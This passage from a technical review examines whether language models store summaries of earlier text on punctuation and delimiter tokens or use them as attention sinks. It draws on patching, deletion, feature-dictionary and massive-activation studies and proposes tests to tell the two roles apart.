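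The scores rank the tokens but don't show what share of the text each one holds. The copy is a language model, so it can guess many words once it has the topic. One could estimate how much it guesses by giving it only the token's original embedding, which contains nothing about the context, and measuring how much worse the score gets. The scores also depend on position. As written, $C$ sums over all the preceding tokens, so it tends to be lower for a token near the start of a fragment. Even an average per token would probably be lower at early positions, where less text has to fit into one vector. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report comparing tokens at matched positions.

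Some tokens may also be easier to decode without holding more information. The tokens with the best reconstructions tend to have vectors whose change between layers can be approximated by a single linear map, though the correlation ranges from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B. The pooling step is also linear, so it might extract information more easily from such tokens.

A simpler test, which didn't include punctuation, gives a similar result for function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions). *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) averaged the vectors of a document's function words at each layer and trained a separate classifier for each layer to sort documents by these averages. Accuracy rose much more steeply across the layers for function words than for content words, until the two were almost equal. A word like "the" has no topic of its own, so the information must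 have come from other words.

### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted whole classes of tokens from prompts and measured the loss of accuracy on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and". For the last column, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation marks that it classified as unnecessary to the meaning.

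| Model and benchmark | Original | No punctuation | No stopwords | No articles | Selected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.347 | 0.386 | 0.377 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.423 | 0.411 | 0.359 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3-8B, BABILong-4k | 0.388 | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.360 |
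| Llama-3.2-3B, BABILong-4k | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| Mistral-7B, BABILong-4k | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.324 | 0.368 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BABILong-4k | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.348 | 0.308 |

Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy in every comparison, but usually by less than deleting stopwords. Llama-3-8B lost 1.1 points on MMLU without punctuation and 6.5 without stopwords. On BABILong-4k, it lost 2.9 and 5.7 points. The only exception was Mistral-7B on BABILong-4k, which lost slightly more without punctuation than without stopwords.

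These losses aren't good evidence that the models had stored context on the deleted tokens. A punctuation mark also shows which words belong together, and deleting it removes that information from the prompt. "Mary went to the kitchen. John took the milk" is harder to read without the period, whatever the model stores there. Stopwords often matter even more to the meaning, since stopword lists commonly include words like "not". Patching avoids this problem by leaving the mark in the text.

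The results for articles also count against the storage explanation. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing the context, yet deleting "a", "an" and "the" did little harm, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong-4k rose by 0.1 points. A token can therefore be useful for reconstructing the context even if removing it has little effect on the model's performance.

Razzhigaev and colleagues put more weight on the deletions by GPT-4o, which were supposed to preserve the meaning. But on BABILong-4k, removing every stopword and punctuation mark left Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with accuracies of 0.314 and 0.322, and both models did even worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions. It is hard to see how losing fewer storage places could do more harm. GPT-4o may have damaged the long passages in another way, such as by dropping a relevant fact, or the differences may be noise; the published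 accuracies have no error bars.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced all the punctuation within a given distance of a target word with newlines and measured how much the target's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content words. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B at 20 or 21 distances each. Replacing the punctuation lowered the target's probability more than replacing the content words did in only 1 of the 62 comparisons.

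Replacing a token with a newline is a fairer comparison than deleting it, but a newline is also a separator, so the model could have stored the same information there. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that a newline has its own structural meaning and that a rare, meaningless token would have been a better replacement. Their estimates also varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

They also inserted commas between neighboring content words, as a rough substitute for clause boundaries, and inserted random content words elsewhere as a control. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. In LLaMA-3.2-3B at 50 tokens, the commas moved the target up by 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for the random words. Commas placed this way also did better than commas at regular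 intervals, so their position seems to matter. But a random word in a random place adds misleading content, which a comma doesn't. Inserting another nearly meaningless token in the same places would show whether commas have any special benefit.

### Sentence boundaries and the use of earlier text

A period can affect later predictions without holding a summary of its sentence, simply by marking where the sentence ends. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured this effect in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models had to predict the next word of an article from the 100 words before it. The researchers left the last 1 to 20 words intact and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. They then compared the predictions with those from the full text:

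$$\mathrm{Deficit}(w,d) = \mathrm{JS}(N_{w,d}, M_{w,d})$$

Here $w$ is the number of intact words and $d$ is the distance back to the start of the current sentence. $N$ and $M$ are the model's probabilities for the next word given the full text and the altered text, respectively. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

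The deficit shrank as the intact part grew, dropped sharply once the intact part extended past the start of the current sentence, and then leveled off. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no sharp drop, so the effect comes from training. When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark from the input, the drop nearly disappeared. When they kept the punctuation but swapped nouns and verbs until the sentences made no sense, the drop got smaller but remained. Both models therefore depend mainly on the punctuation mark to separate the sentences, and much less on grammar or meaning.

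Replacing the earlier sentences with random words should also corrupt any summary of them stored on the period. If next-word prediction depended heavily on that summary, the replacement should do a lot of damage even with the current sentence intact. The sharp drop means the replacement does much less damage than that. So on average, the period seems to limit the influence of earlier text more than it passes on information about it. A summary could still matter occasionally, such as when a later sentence depends on John's attitude.

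A punctuation mark can apparently carry information about a clause without cutting off the text before it. Liu and Ding tested commas followed by words like "and" or "but". The drop at these commas was clear in both models in Chinese, but in English it was weak in Qwen2.5-1.5B and absent in GPT-2. Yet English commas in the party stories held information about sentiment that several models used.

Sentence structure also affects models' activations. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* used word swaps to measure how much earlier text influences a model's activations, and found a change from windows that depend on position to ones that depend on the text's structure. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran a large language model on stories that people had read in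 an earlier experiment. At the ends of sentences, nearby hidden states varied in more independent directions, and a larger change in the hidden state followed. Boundaries helped explain these changes even after the researchers accounted for memory load and other measures of processing difficulty, but explained much less of how unlikely the next token was under the model. The model therefore reorganizes its activations around a boundary, but this could happen whether or not it stores a summary.

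### What do the features on punctuation represent?

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features, which together are called a dictionary. If a period mainly holds a summary of the preceding text, the features active on it should describe that text.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, examined 36,864 features from one layer of the small open model SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 contexts that activated it most and had GPT-5 mini write a short description. They found a cluster of features for punctuation, including one for the ends of sentences, one for various sentence boundaries, and a rare one for dashes and list markers. These descriptions mention the kind of boundary but not the content of the text before it.

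The descriptions may miss some of that content. The contexts given to GPT-5 mini had the active token highlighted. If all 16 highlighted tokens were periods after complaints, it could easily describe the feature as "sentence endings", even if the complaints activated it. The dictionary also covers the MLPs, whereas attention brings in information from other positions. Features about earlier text do exist on separators in other models, such as one in Gemma 2 9B that was active at a newline when the next line had to rhyme with "night".

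Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, counted how many features each token can activate. They ran Gemma 2 9B on about 5 million tokens of text, using a dictionary of about a million features for each of three layers. The table shows what share of the features activated at least once on the most common tokens.

| Tokens counted | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
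|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Period and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Period, comma, "the" and newline | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| Ten most common tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

Half of the features in layer 20 appear on a period at some point in the sample, so the vector there must vary a great deal with the surrounding text and not just mark the end of a sentence. But a feature counts if it activates even once, and periods occur far more often than rare words. Sampling the same number of occurrences of each token would show how much of the difference comes from frequency. The count also doesn't measure how many features are active on a typical period or whether later tokens use them.

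### How training can reward storage for later use

During training, the loss at each position measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It isn't obvious why this would lead a model to store information at a comma when that information helps only 30 tokens later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the training signal into parts to explain how this can happen.

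Imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights. The loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ then depends on the copies at $j$ and all earlier positions, because of the causal mask. In reality, every position uses the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient of the total loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is the sum

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

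The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions.

These later losses reach a comma through its keys and values. Take a single attention head in which the comma, at position $c$, has the value $v_c = W_V h_c$. A later token $t$ puts a weight of $A_{tc}$ on it and receives the weighted sum $r_t$. The part of the gradient that passes back to the comma's hidden state through its value is

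$$A_{tc}\, W_V^\top \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial r_t}$$

A second part of the gradient passes through the key and is also proportional to $A_{tc}$. Training can therefore make the comma's content more useful to a later token only if that token already attends to the comma to some degree. Useful content could then attract more attention, which would strengthen the gradient. This is true of any earlier token, so the gradient can explain how storage develops but not why it would develop at punctuation.

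Information at a comma may also help later tokens by accident. Wu and colleagues call this "breadcrumbs", where the model computes something to predict the next token and the result also happens to be useful at later positions. They distinguish it from "pre-caching", where the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token.

The party stories show how hard it can be to tell pre-caching from a by-product of next-token prediction. The comma after "John hates parties" is followed by "and", as it would be if he loved them, so his attitude hardly helps predict the next token, which suggests pre-caching. But after other commas the next word might be "but" or an adjective, which sentiment helps predict. The model uses the same weights at every comma, so the sentiment in the party stories could still be a by-product.

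### Training a model to ignore the future

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states. These models can still learn to use information from earlier positions when predicting later tokens, but training no longer changes the earlier hidden states to improve those predictions.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching is very useful. At random positions, the model had to compute a complicated function of each of the previous ten inputs and add up the results. This is much easier if the model has already computed the function at each position. When 30% of positions required the sum, a normally trained model had an error of 0.003. A myopic model had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the normal model had computed the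 function in advance.

Ordinary text gave a very different result. A normally trained GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28, a myopic one 3.40, and one that couldn't use earlier tokens 5.33. Using earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. In a model this small, most of the benefit of context seems to come from breadcrumbs.

The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest is the same size as the model in the party-story circuit, so pre-caching is a more plausible explanation there than in GPT-2. But the training texts were all only 64 tokens long, which leaves little opportunity for information to become useful much later. Wu and colleagues also didn't examine punctuation separately. One could train Pythia-2.8b normally and myopically on longer texts,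 then patch the commas in each version. If most of the commas' effect remained under myopic training, pre-caching wouldn't be needed to explain it.

Later work on Gemma 2 also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens a few positions ahead from the residual stream. Features that the model had learned through pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that served the next token directly. But the maps predicted at most five tokens ahead, far less than the distance between John's comma and the question about him. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the amount of preparation also depends on the task. The computation before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but it also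 contained a lot of information about tokens further ahead in models trained to find paths.

### The function-token hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both punctuation and common words. They define function tokens as the 122 most common tokens in a large sample of training text, which make up 40% of it. In their view, these tokens reactivate the features of the context that best predict what comes next. A function token often comes before a new phrase or sentence, and predicting how that will begin requires more of the context than finishing a familiar phrase does. Training on these difficult predictions would lead the model to collect useful features at function tokens.

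If the hypothesis is right, content tokens should be hardest to predict when they follow function tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch to check this, and it was true of both throughout training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss for a content token was 4.27 after a function token and 3.08 after another content token. The loss for a function token was 1.87 after another function token and 1.64 after a content token.

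The high loss doesn't show that the model collects more context in response. Many different nouns can follow "the", so some of the loss would remain however much information the model had. The argument is also weaker for periods than for articles, because the token after a period is often a common word such as "The". A more direct test would omit the losses at function tokens during training and check whether those tokens still accumulated as much context.

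Zhang and colleagues also followed individual features in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. In a prompt asking for the capital of Russia in Chinese, the features for "Speak Chinese" and "Russia" became active at those words and again at the colon, "the" and the newline. When the researchers asked where Mount Fuji is and activated the "Russia" feature at the final newline, the model answered "Russia". But the newline was the last token of the prompt, as in Jacopin's test with "around", so this isn't evidence that later tokens read features from punctuation in the middle of a text.

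The replacement tests by Dangal and Shakya provide a partial check from outside, with mixed results. In OPT-1.3B, losing prepositions did more damage than losing an equal number of content words at 16 of 21 distances, while losing articles did so at only 2 and losing punctuation at none. Dangal and Shakya suggest that OPT needs prepositions as anchors because it encodes each token's absolute position, whereas LLaMA encodes relative distances. But GPT-2 also encodes absolute positions, and losing prepositions did more damage there at only 7 of 20 distances. They attribute the difference partly to GPT-2 having fewer layers, which a comparison of so few models can't confirm.

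### Do separators hold context because they are common?

Researchers who developed a method of saving memory by keeping separators have proposed a simpler explanation. Commas and periods occur so often in training that they become the most common context for every other token. This supposedly makes their embeddings more similar to those of other tokens, which raises their attention scores with those tokens. They also argue that these scores can't be too small because the model has to generate separators frequently. Tokens with high mutual attention would then take in more of each other's information, so a separator would end up summarizing its segment.

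The last step doesn't follow, because the causal mask rules out mutual attention. A later word can read from a comma but can't add information to it. The comma's attention weights also sum to 1, like every other token's, so it can't attend more in total than they do. And because separate matrices produce the queries and keys, two tokens with similar embeddings don't necessarily have a high attention score. Frequency may still matter by giving the model more opportunities to learn to store information in commas.

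The proposal includes no test that separates the effect of frequency from that of marking a boundary. Semicolons would be useful for this because they mark boundaries but are much rarer than commas. If frequency is what matters, a semicolon should hold less information about the clause before it than a comma in the same place.

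## Does heavy attention to delimiters mean that information is read from them?

Language models often attend heavily to punctuation, but this alone doesn't show that they read information from it. If a comma holds a summary of its clause, heads that use the summary should attend to the comma. But a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant to it. In that case, the head could put the weight on a comma that contributes almost nothing to its output. An attention map can look the same in both cases because it shows only the weights.

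### BERT and the no-operation hypothesis

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the base version of BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage was up to 128 tokens long and had two paragraphs, with a special separator token after each. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received over half of all attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens. In the deepest layers, heads often attended to periods and commas instead.

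Clark and colleagues doubted that the special separator collects information about its paragraph for other heads to read, an idea much like the summarization motif. To build a summary, heads at the separator would have to attend broadly over the paragraph, but more than 90% of their attention went to the two separators. Other heads seemed to use the separator as a default. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that this attention is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

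They also measured how much BERT's loss $\ell$ would change after a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the effect was very small for the special separator. If $r_i$ is the weighted sum of values that a head computes at token $i$, the effect of the weight on token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i}$$

It is small when the value vector $v_j$ is short, or when it points in a direction that makes little difference to the prediction.

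This argument is about a token that BERT's designers added, and doesn't necessarily apply to periods and commas. Kobayashi and colleagues studied both on almost the same passages, measuring the length of the vector that a head adds for each token. Punctuation and special tokens generally contributed little despite their large weights. For the special separator, the weight and the length of the transformed value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was only −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for other words. The no-op explanation therefore fits the special separator much better than ordinary punctuation.

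Word frequency may explain part of the effect for punctuation, since BERT's transformed vectors are shorter for common words in general. The results are also averages over many heads, so a few heads that read a lot from commas could easily go unnoticed.

### A large weight on a short vector

In this invented example, a head at the word "very" puts 80% of its attention on a comma.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of the total |
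|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 24% |
| "hates" | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 68% |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 8% |

The comma gets more than five times as much attention as "hates" but contributes about a third as much. Someone looking at the attention map would conclude that the head reads the comma, when it mostly reads the word. (The last column is a rough guide, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out when the head adds them.)

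### Attention sinks

Models that generate text show a similar pattern at the start of the text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, but the models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, with 1 being perfect. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

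Xiao and colleagues found that heads beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, and they named such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the first four tokens of a 65,000-token book with newlines, Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. The model therefore depended on having tokens in those positions, but hardly at all on their original content. The first tokens are convenient sinks because every later token can attend to them.

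The collapse shows why deleting a token is a poor test of whether it stores anything. Deleting the comma in the invented example raises the weight on "hates" from 0.15 to 0.75, so the head adds five times as much from that word. If this happens in hundreds of heads at once, the model can fail badly even if the deleted token held no information about the text.

### Why the first period can become a sink

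In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced attention sinks to a few very large activations in the residual stream. A typical activation in LLaMA2-7B has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four in a text are in the hundreds or thousands. These always occur in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token of the text and the first period or newline. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. From layer 3 on, most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them.

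Other models have them in different places.

| Where massive activations occur | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters including commas, and some words such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters are a good place for these numbers because a model loses little information by overwriting a token with so little meaning. This makes it harder to tell sinks from summaries, because a comma's lack of meaning supposedly also makes it a good place to store a summary.

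A massive activation makes it hard for heads to read anything else from the same token. Before each attention layer, the model normalizes the vector at every position. LLaMA2 does this by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its numbers. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 numbers per token, so a single value of 2,600 makes the divisor at least 2,600/√4,096, or about 41. An ordinary activation of 0.2 then becomes 0.005. So the keys and values at that token depend almost entirely on the massive activations, which are nearly the same in every text.

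Sun and colleagues confirmed this by looking at what attention heads take from these tokens. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first word and the first period together added nearly the same vector at every later position, and the vector was very similar for other inputs. They also found that setting the massive activations to zero where they first appear destroyed LLaMA2-7B's ability to predict text and reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts changed almost nothing, so the model needs these activations even though they don't carry information about the particular text.

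In LLaMA2-7B, the first period in a text is therefore unlikely to hold a summary that later tokens read. This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's finding that periods in LLaMA-2 models hold information about whether a statement is true. They tested the period of the third statement in a prompt, which would not have been the first period. In the 13-billion-parameter model they tested, periods don't have massive activations.

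### What sinks do for a model

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models under many conditions to see what produces sinks. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In their standard setup, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. They also found sinks when they gave existing models random tokens instead of sentences, which would be strange if the heads were retrieving meaningful information.

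One of their experiments comes close to directly testing the no-op idea. They gave each head an extra key with a value fixed at zero, so attending to it would add nothing to the head's output. About 73% of heads used it as a sink, almost none still used the first token, and the model predicted text as well as before. When the researchers gave the extra key a nonzero value vector and made that vector longer, heads stopped using the key and some went back to the first token. These heads apparently need a target that adds as little as possible.

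Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, sinks came back when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid scores to add up to 1, so the fixed total seems to be at least part of the cause. But they studied only sinks on the first token and left those on periods and newlines to future work.

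Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why a model would benefit from heads that do so little. Attention averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful, which they call over-mixing. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token.

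If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least 80% of their attention to the start token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many when trained on longer texts.

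Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. In the example they plot, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest. So the head reads information from the apostrophe when there is one and does almost nothing otherwise. However, because no earlier layer has moved anything to the apostrophe, the head can only detect that it is there, not read a summary of the text from it.

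### Secondary sinks and image delimiters

A token can also become a sink partway through a model. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, looked for sinks in 11 model families. In DeepSeek-14B, they found tokens that behave normally up to layer 22, where an MLP turns their vectors towards the direction of the start token's vector. After that, these tokens attract a lot of attention and have unusually short value vectors. Such secondary sinks typically occur on tokens with little meaning, anywhere in the text, and last 2 to 22 layers.

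Until this change happens, the token is available for ordinary use, so it could in principle hold a summary that heads read in layer 15 and then become a sink in layer 22. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether any token does this. Secondary sinks occur in Qwen models and some close relatives, but not in CodeLlama and several other families, and they are weak or absent in small models without extra training on mathematics.

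Delimiters between images behave differently from both the start token and BERT's special separator. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) examines models that receive several images in one prompt, with special tokens marking where each image begins and ends. These tokens get a lot of attention, and the usual sink gets less when they are present. They attend mainly to the contents of their own image. Clark and colleagues had expected roughly this pattern from a token that collects information, but didn't find it in BERT. The 2026 paper nevertheless describes the delimiters as local bias terms rather than summaries. A token must attend to a segment to summarize it, but that attention doesn't show that the model later uses the result.

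### Models without sinks

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) removes the need for a sink by giving each head a way to turn itself down. In the version that *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector $x$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$g_h(x) = \sigma(x W_h^g), \qquad \text{output}_h = g_h(x) \cdot \text{head}_h$$

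Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_h^g$ is a learned matrix for head $h$. The attention weights still add up to 1, but a gate of 0.01 makes the head's output negligible whichever tokens it attends to.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that giving each head its own gate reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all heads shared one gate, it was still 30.1%. This supports the idea that sinks let individual heads switch off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* also reports that gating the value vectors instead eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. A token can therefore be a sink without having a massive activation, so a comma that lacks one may still be a sink.

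The experiments on commas would be worth repeating on gated models. If heads attended to commas only because they needed a sink, most of that attention should disappear. A head with a closed gate can still attend to any token without affecting its output, so researchers would also have to multiply the value-weighted attention by the gate.

### The attention maps behind SepLLM

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that saves memory by keeping separators and discarding most of the words between them. The idea came from attention maps. The example in the main text shows maps from several layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processes a math problem, with commas and periods receiving more attention than nouns and verbs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model compresses each segment into the separator after it and retrieves the information from there.

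The maps don't support that conclusion on their own. A sink would produce the same bright columns at the commas and periods, and the maps don't include the value vectors, so they can't show how much the heads move from those tokens. Even a long value vector could be the same in every text, like the one that LLaMA2-7B adds from its first period. And if the comma contributes something specific to this problem, the maps don't show whether it is the number 48, the month or the fact that a clause has ended.

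The pattern of attention can hint at whether a delimiter is a sink or a store of information. A sink should attract attention from almost every later token, while a store should attract it mainly from tokens for which its contents are relevant. In the party stories, when the question is about John, the heads that read commas in Pythia-2.8b attend to the comma after John's attitude and not to the one after Mary's. This is hard to explain if the comma is only a sink. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparable pattern for the Natalia problem.

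Patching would be a more direct test. One could run a second version in which Natalia has 60 customers and copy the value vectors at its first comma into the original run. The total for April and May is 72 clips in the original and 90 in the second version, so if the model's answer moved towards 90, the comma would have carried the number of customers or something computed from it. Chen and colleagues also test their idea by hiding the words between separators and measuring the effect on benchmarks, and those results are better evidence than the maps.

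### Learned gates on punctuation

Another 2025 result seems to show that punctuation is important throughout a model. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added gates to Llama-3.2-1B to find out which computations it could skip. Each gate scales what an attention or MLP module adds to a token:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + o_\ell \odot g_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $o_\ell$ is the module's output, $g_\ell$ is the gate, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. Training penalized large gates, so a gate should stay high only where the module's output is worth adding. In a sample problem about a man selling horses, the start token and the punctuation marks had especially high gates "across all layers".

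That claim comes from one short text, and the paper's introduction limits the pattern to early layers. Laitenberger and colleagues also averaged the gates for every token in the vocabulary over three benchmarks. The start token ranked first by about 0.01, and the tokens ranked after it were separated by less than 0.001. These averages confirm that the start token stands out, but not that punctuation does. Their comparison of token types covers numbers, nouns, verbs and prepositions but has no separate category for punctuation.

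Even a clear result for punctuation would leave the question open, because the gate at a comma controls what the model writes there, not what later tokens read from it. A high gate would be consistent with the comma holding a summary, which some module has to write, but also with the comma being a sink, because a module has to write the massive activation that attracts the attention. For the same reason, the high gate at the start token isn't evidence against that token being a sink, although Laitenberger and colleagues argue that it is.

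### Tests that distinguish a store from a sink

If a token is only an attention sink, its contribution should be small or stay the same from text to text. Changing the contents of a token that stores information should change the model's answer in a predictable way.

| Test | Expected result for a sink | Expected result for a store |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | Can do great damage | Some damage |
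| Multiply attention by the length of the value vector | Usually a small product | A large product |
| Replace the contents with an average over many texts | Almost no effect | Worse performance |
| Swap in the contents of the same token from a different text | Almost no effect | The answer moves towards the other text |

Value-weighted attention is the easiest of these to measure, and it rules out many cases where a head attends heavily to a delimiter but reads little from it. Tigges and colleagues found that the main heads for the party stories in Pythia-2.8b still favored the relevant comma by this measure. But a high value-weighted score isn't conclusive, because a head might be adding the same large vector from the comma in every story.

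Replacing a token's contents with an average avoids that problem. Sun and colleagues tried this on image models with "register" tokens, whose designers believed they would collect information about the whole image. Averaging every register in every layer barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 87.0% in the largest model, so the registers weren't storing anything about the image that the model needed. When Tigges and colleagues did much the same to the commas in film reviews, Pythia-2.8b's accuracy fell by 19 points. The models and tasks are very different, but these results are what one would expect if the registers' contents were the same for every image while the commas' contents varied from review to review.

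Swapping is the strongest test because it tests the predicted direction of the change as well as its size. In the preprint by Tigges and colleagues, swapping the value vectors at the two commas in a party story for those from the opposite story lowered the logit difference by 37%. The attention weights stayed fixed, so the swap would have had no effect if the commas were pure sinks. The period swap in DeepSeek-Coder, which made the model accept a fact from a different puzzle, also suggests that models read information from delimiters.

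A swap with no effect is harder to interpret, because a token that stores information can also give that result if both texts share the information or the model has a second copy of it. Combining the swap with value-weighted attention helps. If heads put a large weight on the token, its value vector is short, and the swap has no effect, the token is most likely an attention sink.

### How one token can be both

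Every head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, so two heads can attend to the same comma but copy different things from it. Suppose the comma after "John hates parties" has a value of −3 along the sentiment direction. One head copies sentiment. At the later word "feels", it gives the comma a weight of 0.4 and adds 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. Another head gives the comma a weight of 0.9 from nearly every later token, but its value matrix turns almost everything at the comma into a constant 0.1, so it adds only 0.09. Averaged over the two heads, the attention weight from "feels" to the comma is 0.65, and most of that comes from the head that copies nothing useful.

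Replacing the comma with the one from "John loves parties" would change the first head's contribution from −1.2 to +1.2 and leave the second's at 0.09. The comma is therefore a store for the first head and a sink for the second, so its role depends on the head. A single head can also switch between the two uses depending on the current token, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does, though it attends to different tokens for each use.

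Massive activations probably limit this kind of sharing. When a token has one, the normalization before each attention layer shrinks everything else at that token for all heads, so no head can easily read a summary there while the massive activation lasts. Sharing is more plausible at a comma that has no massive activation, or in the layers before one appears. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activation at the first period appears in layer 2, so few layers come before it. Many more layers are available at a secondary sink that forms in layer 22.

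Mistral-7B would be a good model for testing this. Sun and colleagues list it among the models with massive activations on commas and periods, yet patching commas and periods in the party stories accounted for a larger share of the total effect in Mistral-7B than in any of the other six models. Neither team reports whether the marks with massive activations were also the ones that produced the effect. One could measure the activations at each mark in the party stories, then patch the marks with and without massive activations separately. If attention sinks can't also store information, nearly all of the effect should come from the marks without massive activations.

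## Can a model discard distant words and keep only the separators?

If the comma after "John hates parties" held everything that later tokens need from those words, a model could delete the words without affecting its later predictions. Chen and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale with SepLLM, a method that can be applied to an existing model without retraining. The model keeps the first few tokens of the text, all the separators and a window of recent tokens, and ignores everything else. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored at most about a point lower on two standard benchmarks. But results on these benchmarks depend little on distant separators, and some other methods that do about as well on them fail when the model has to recall an exact detail.

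### The mask

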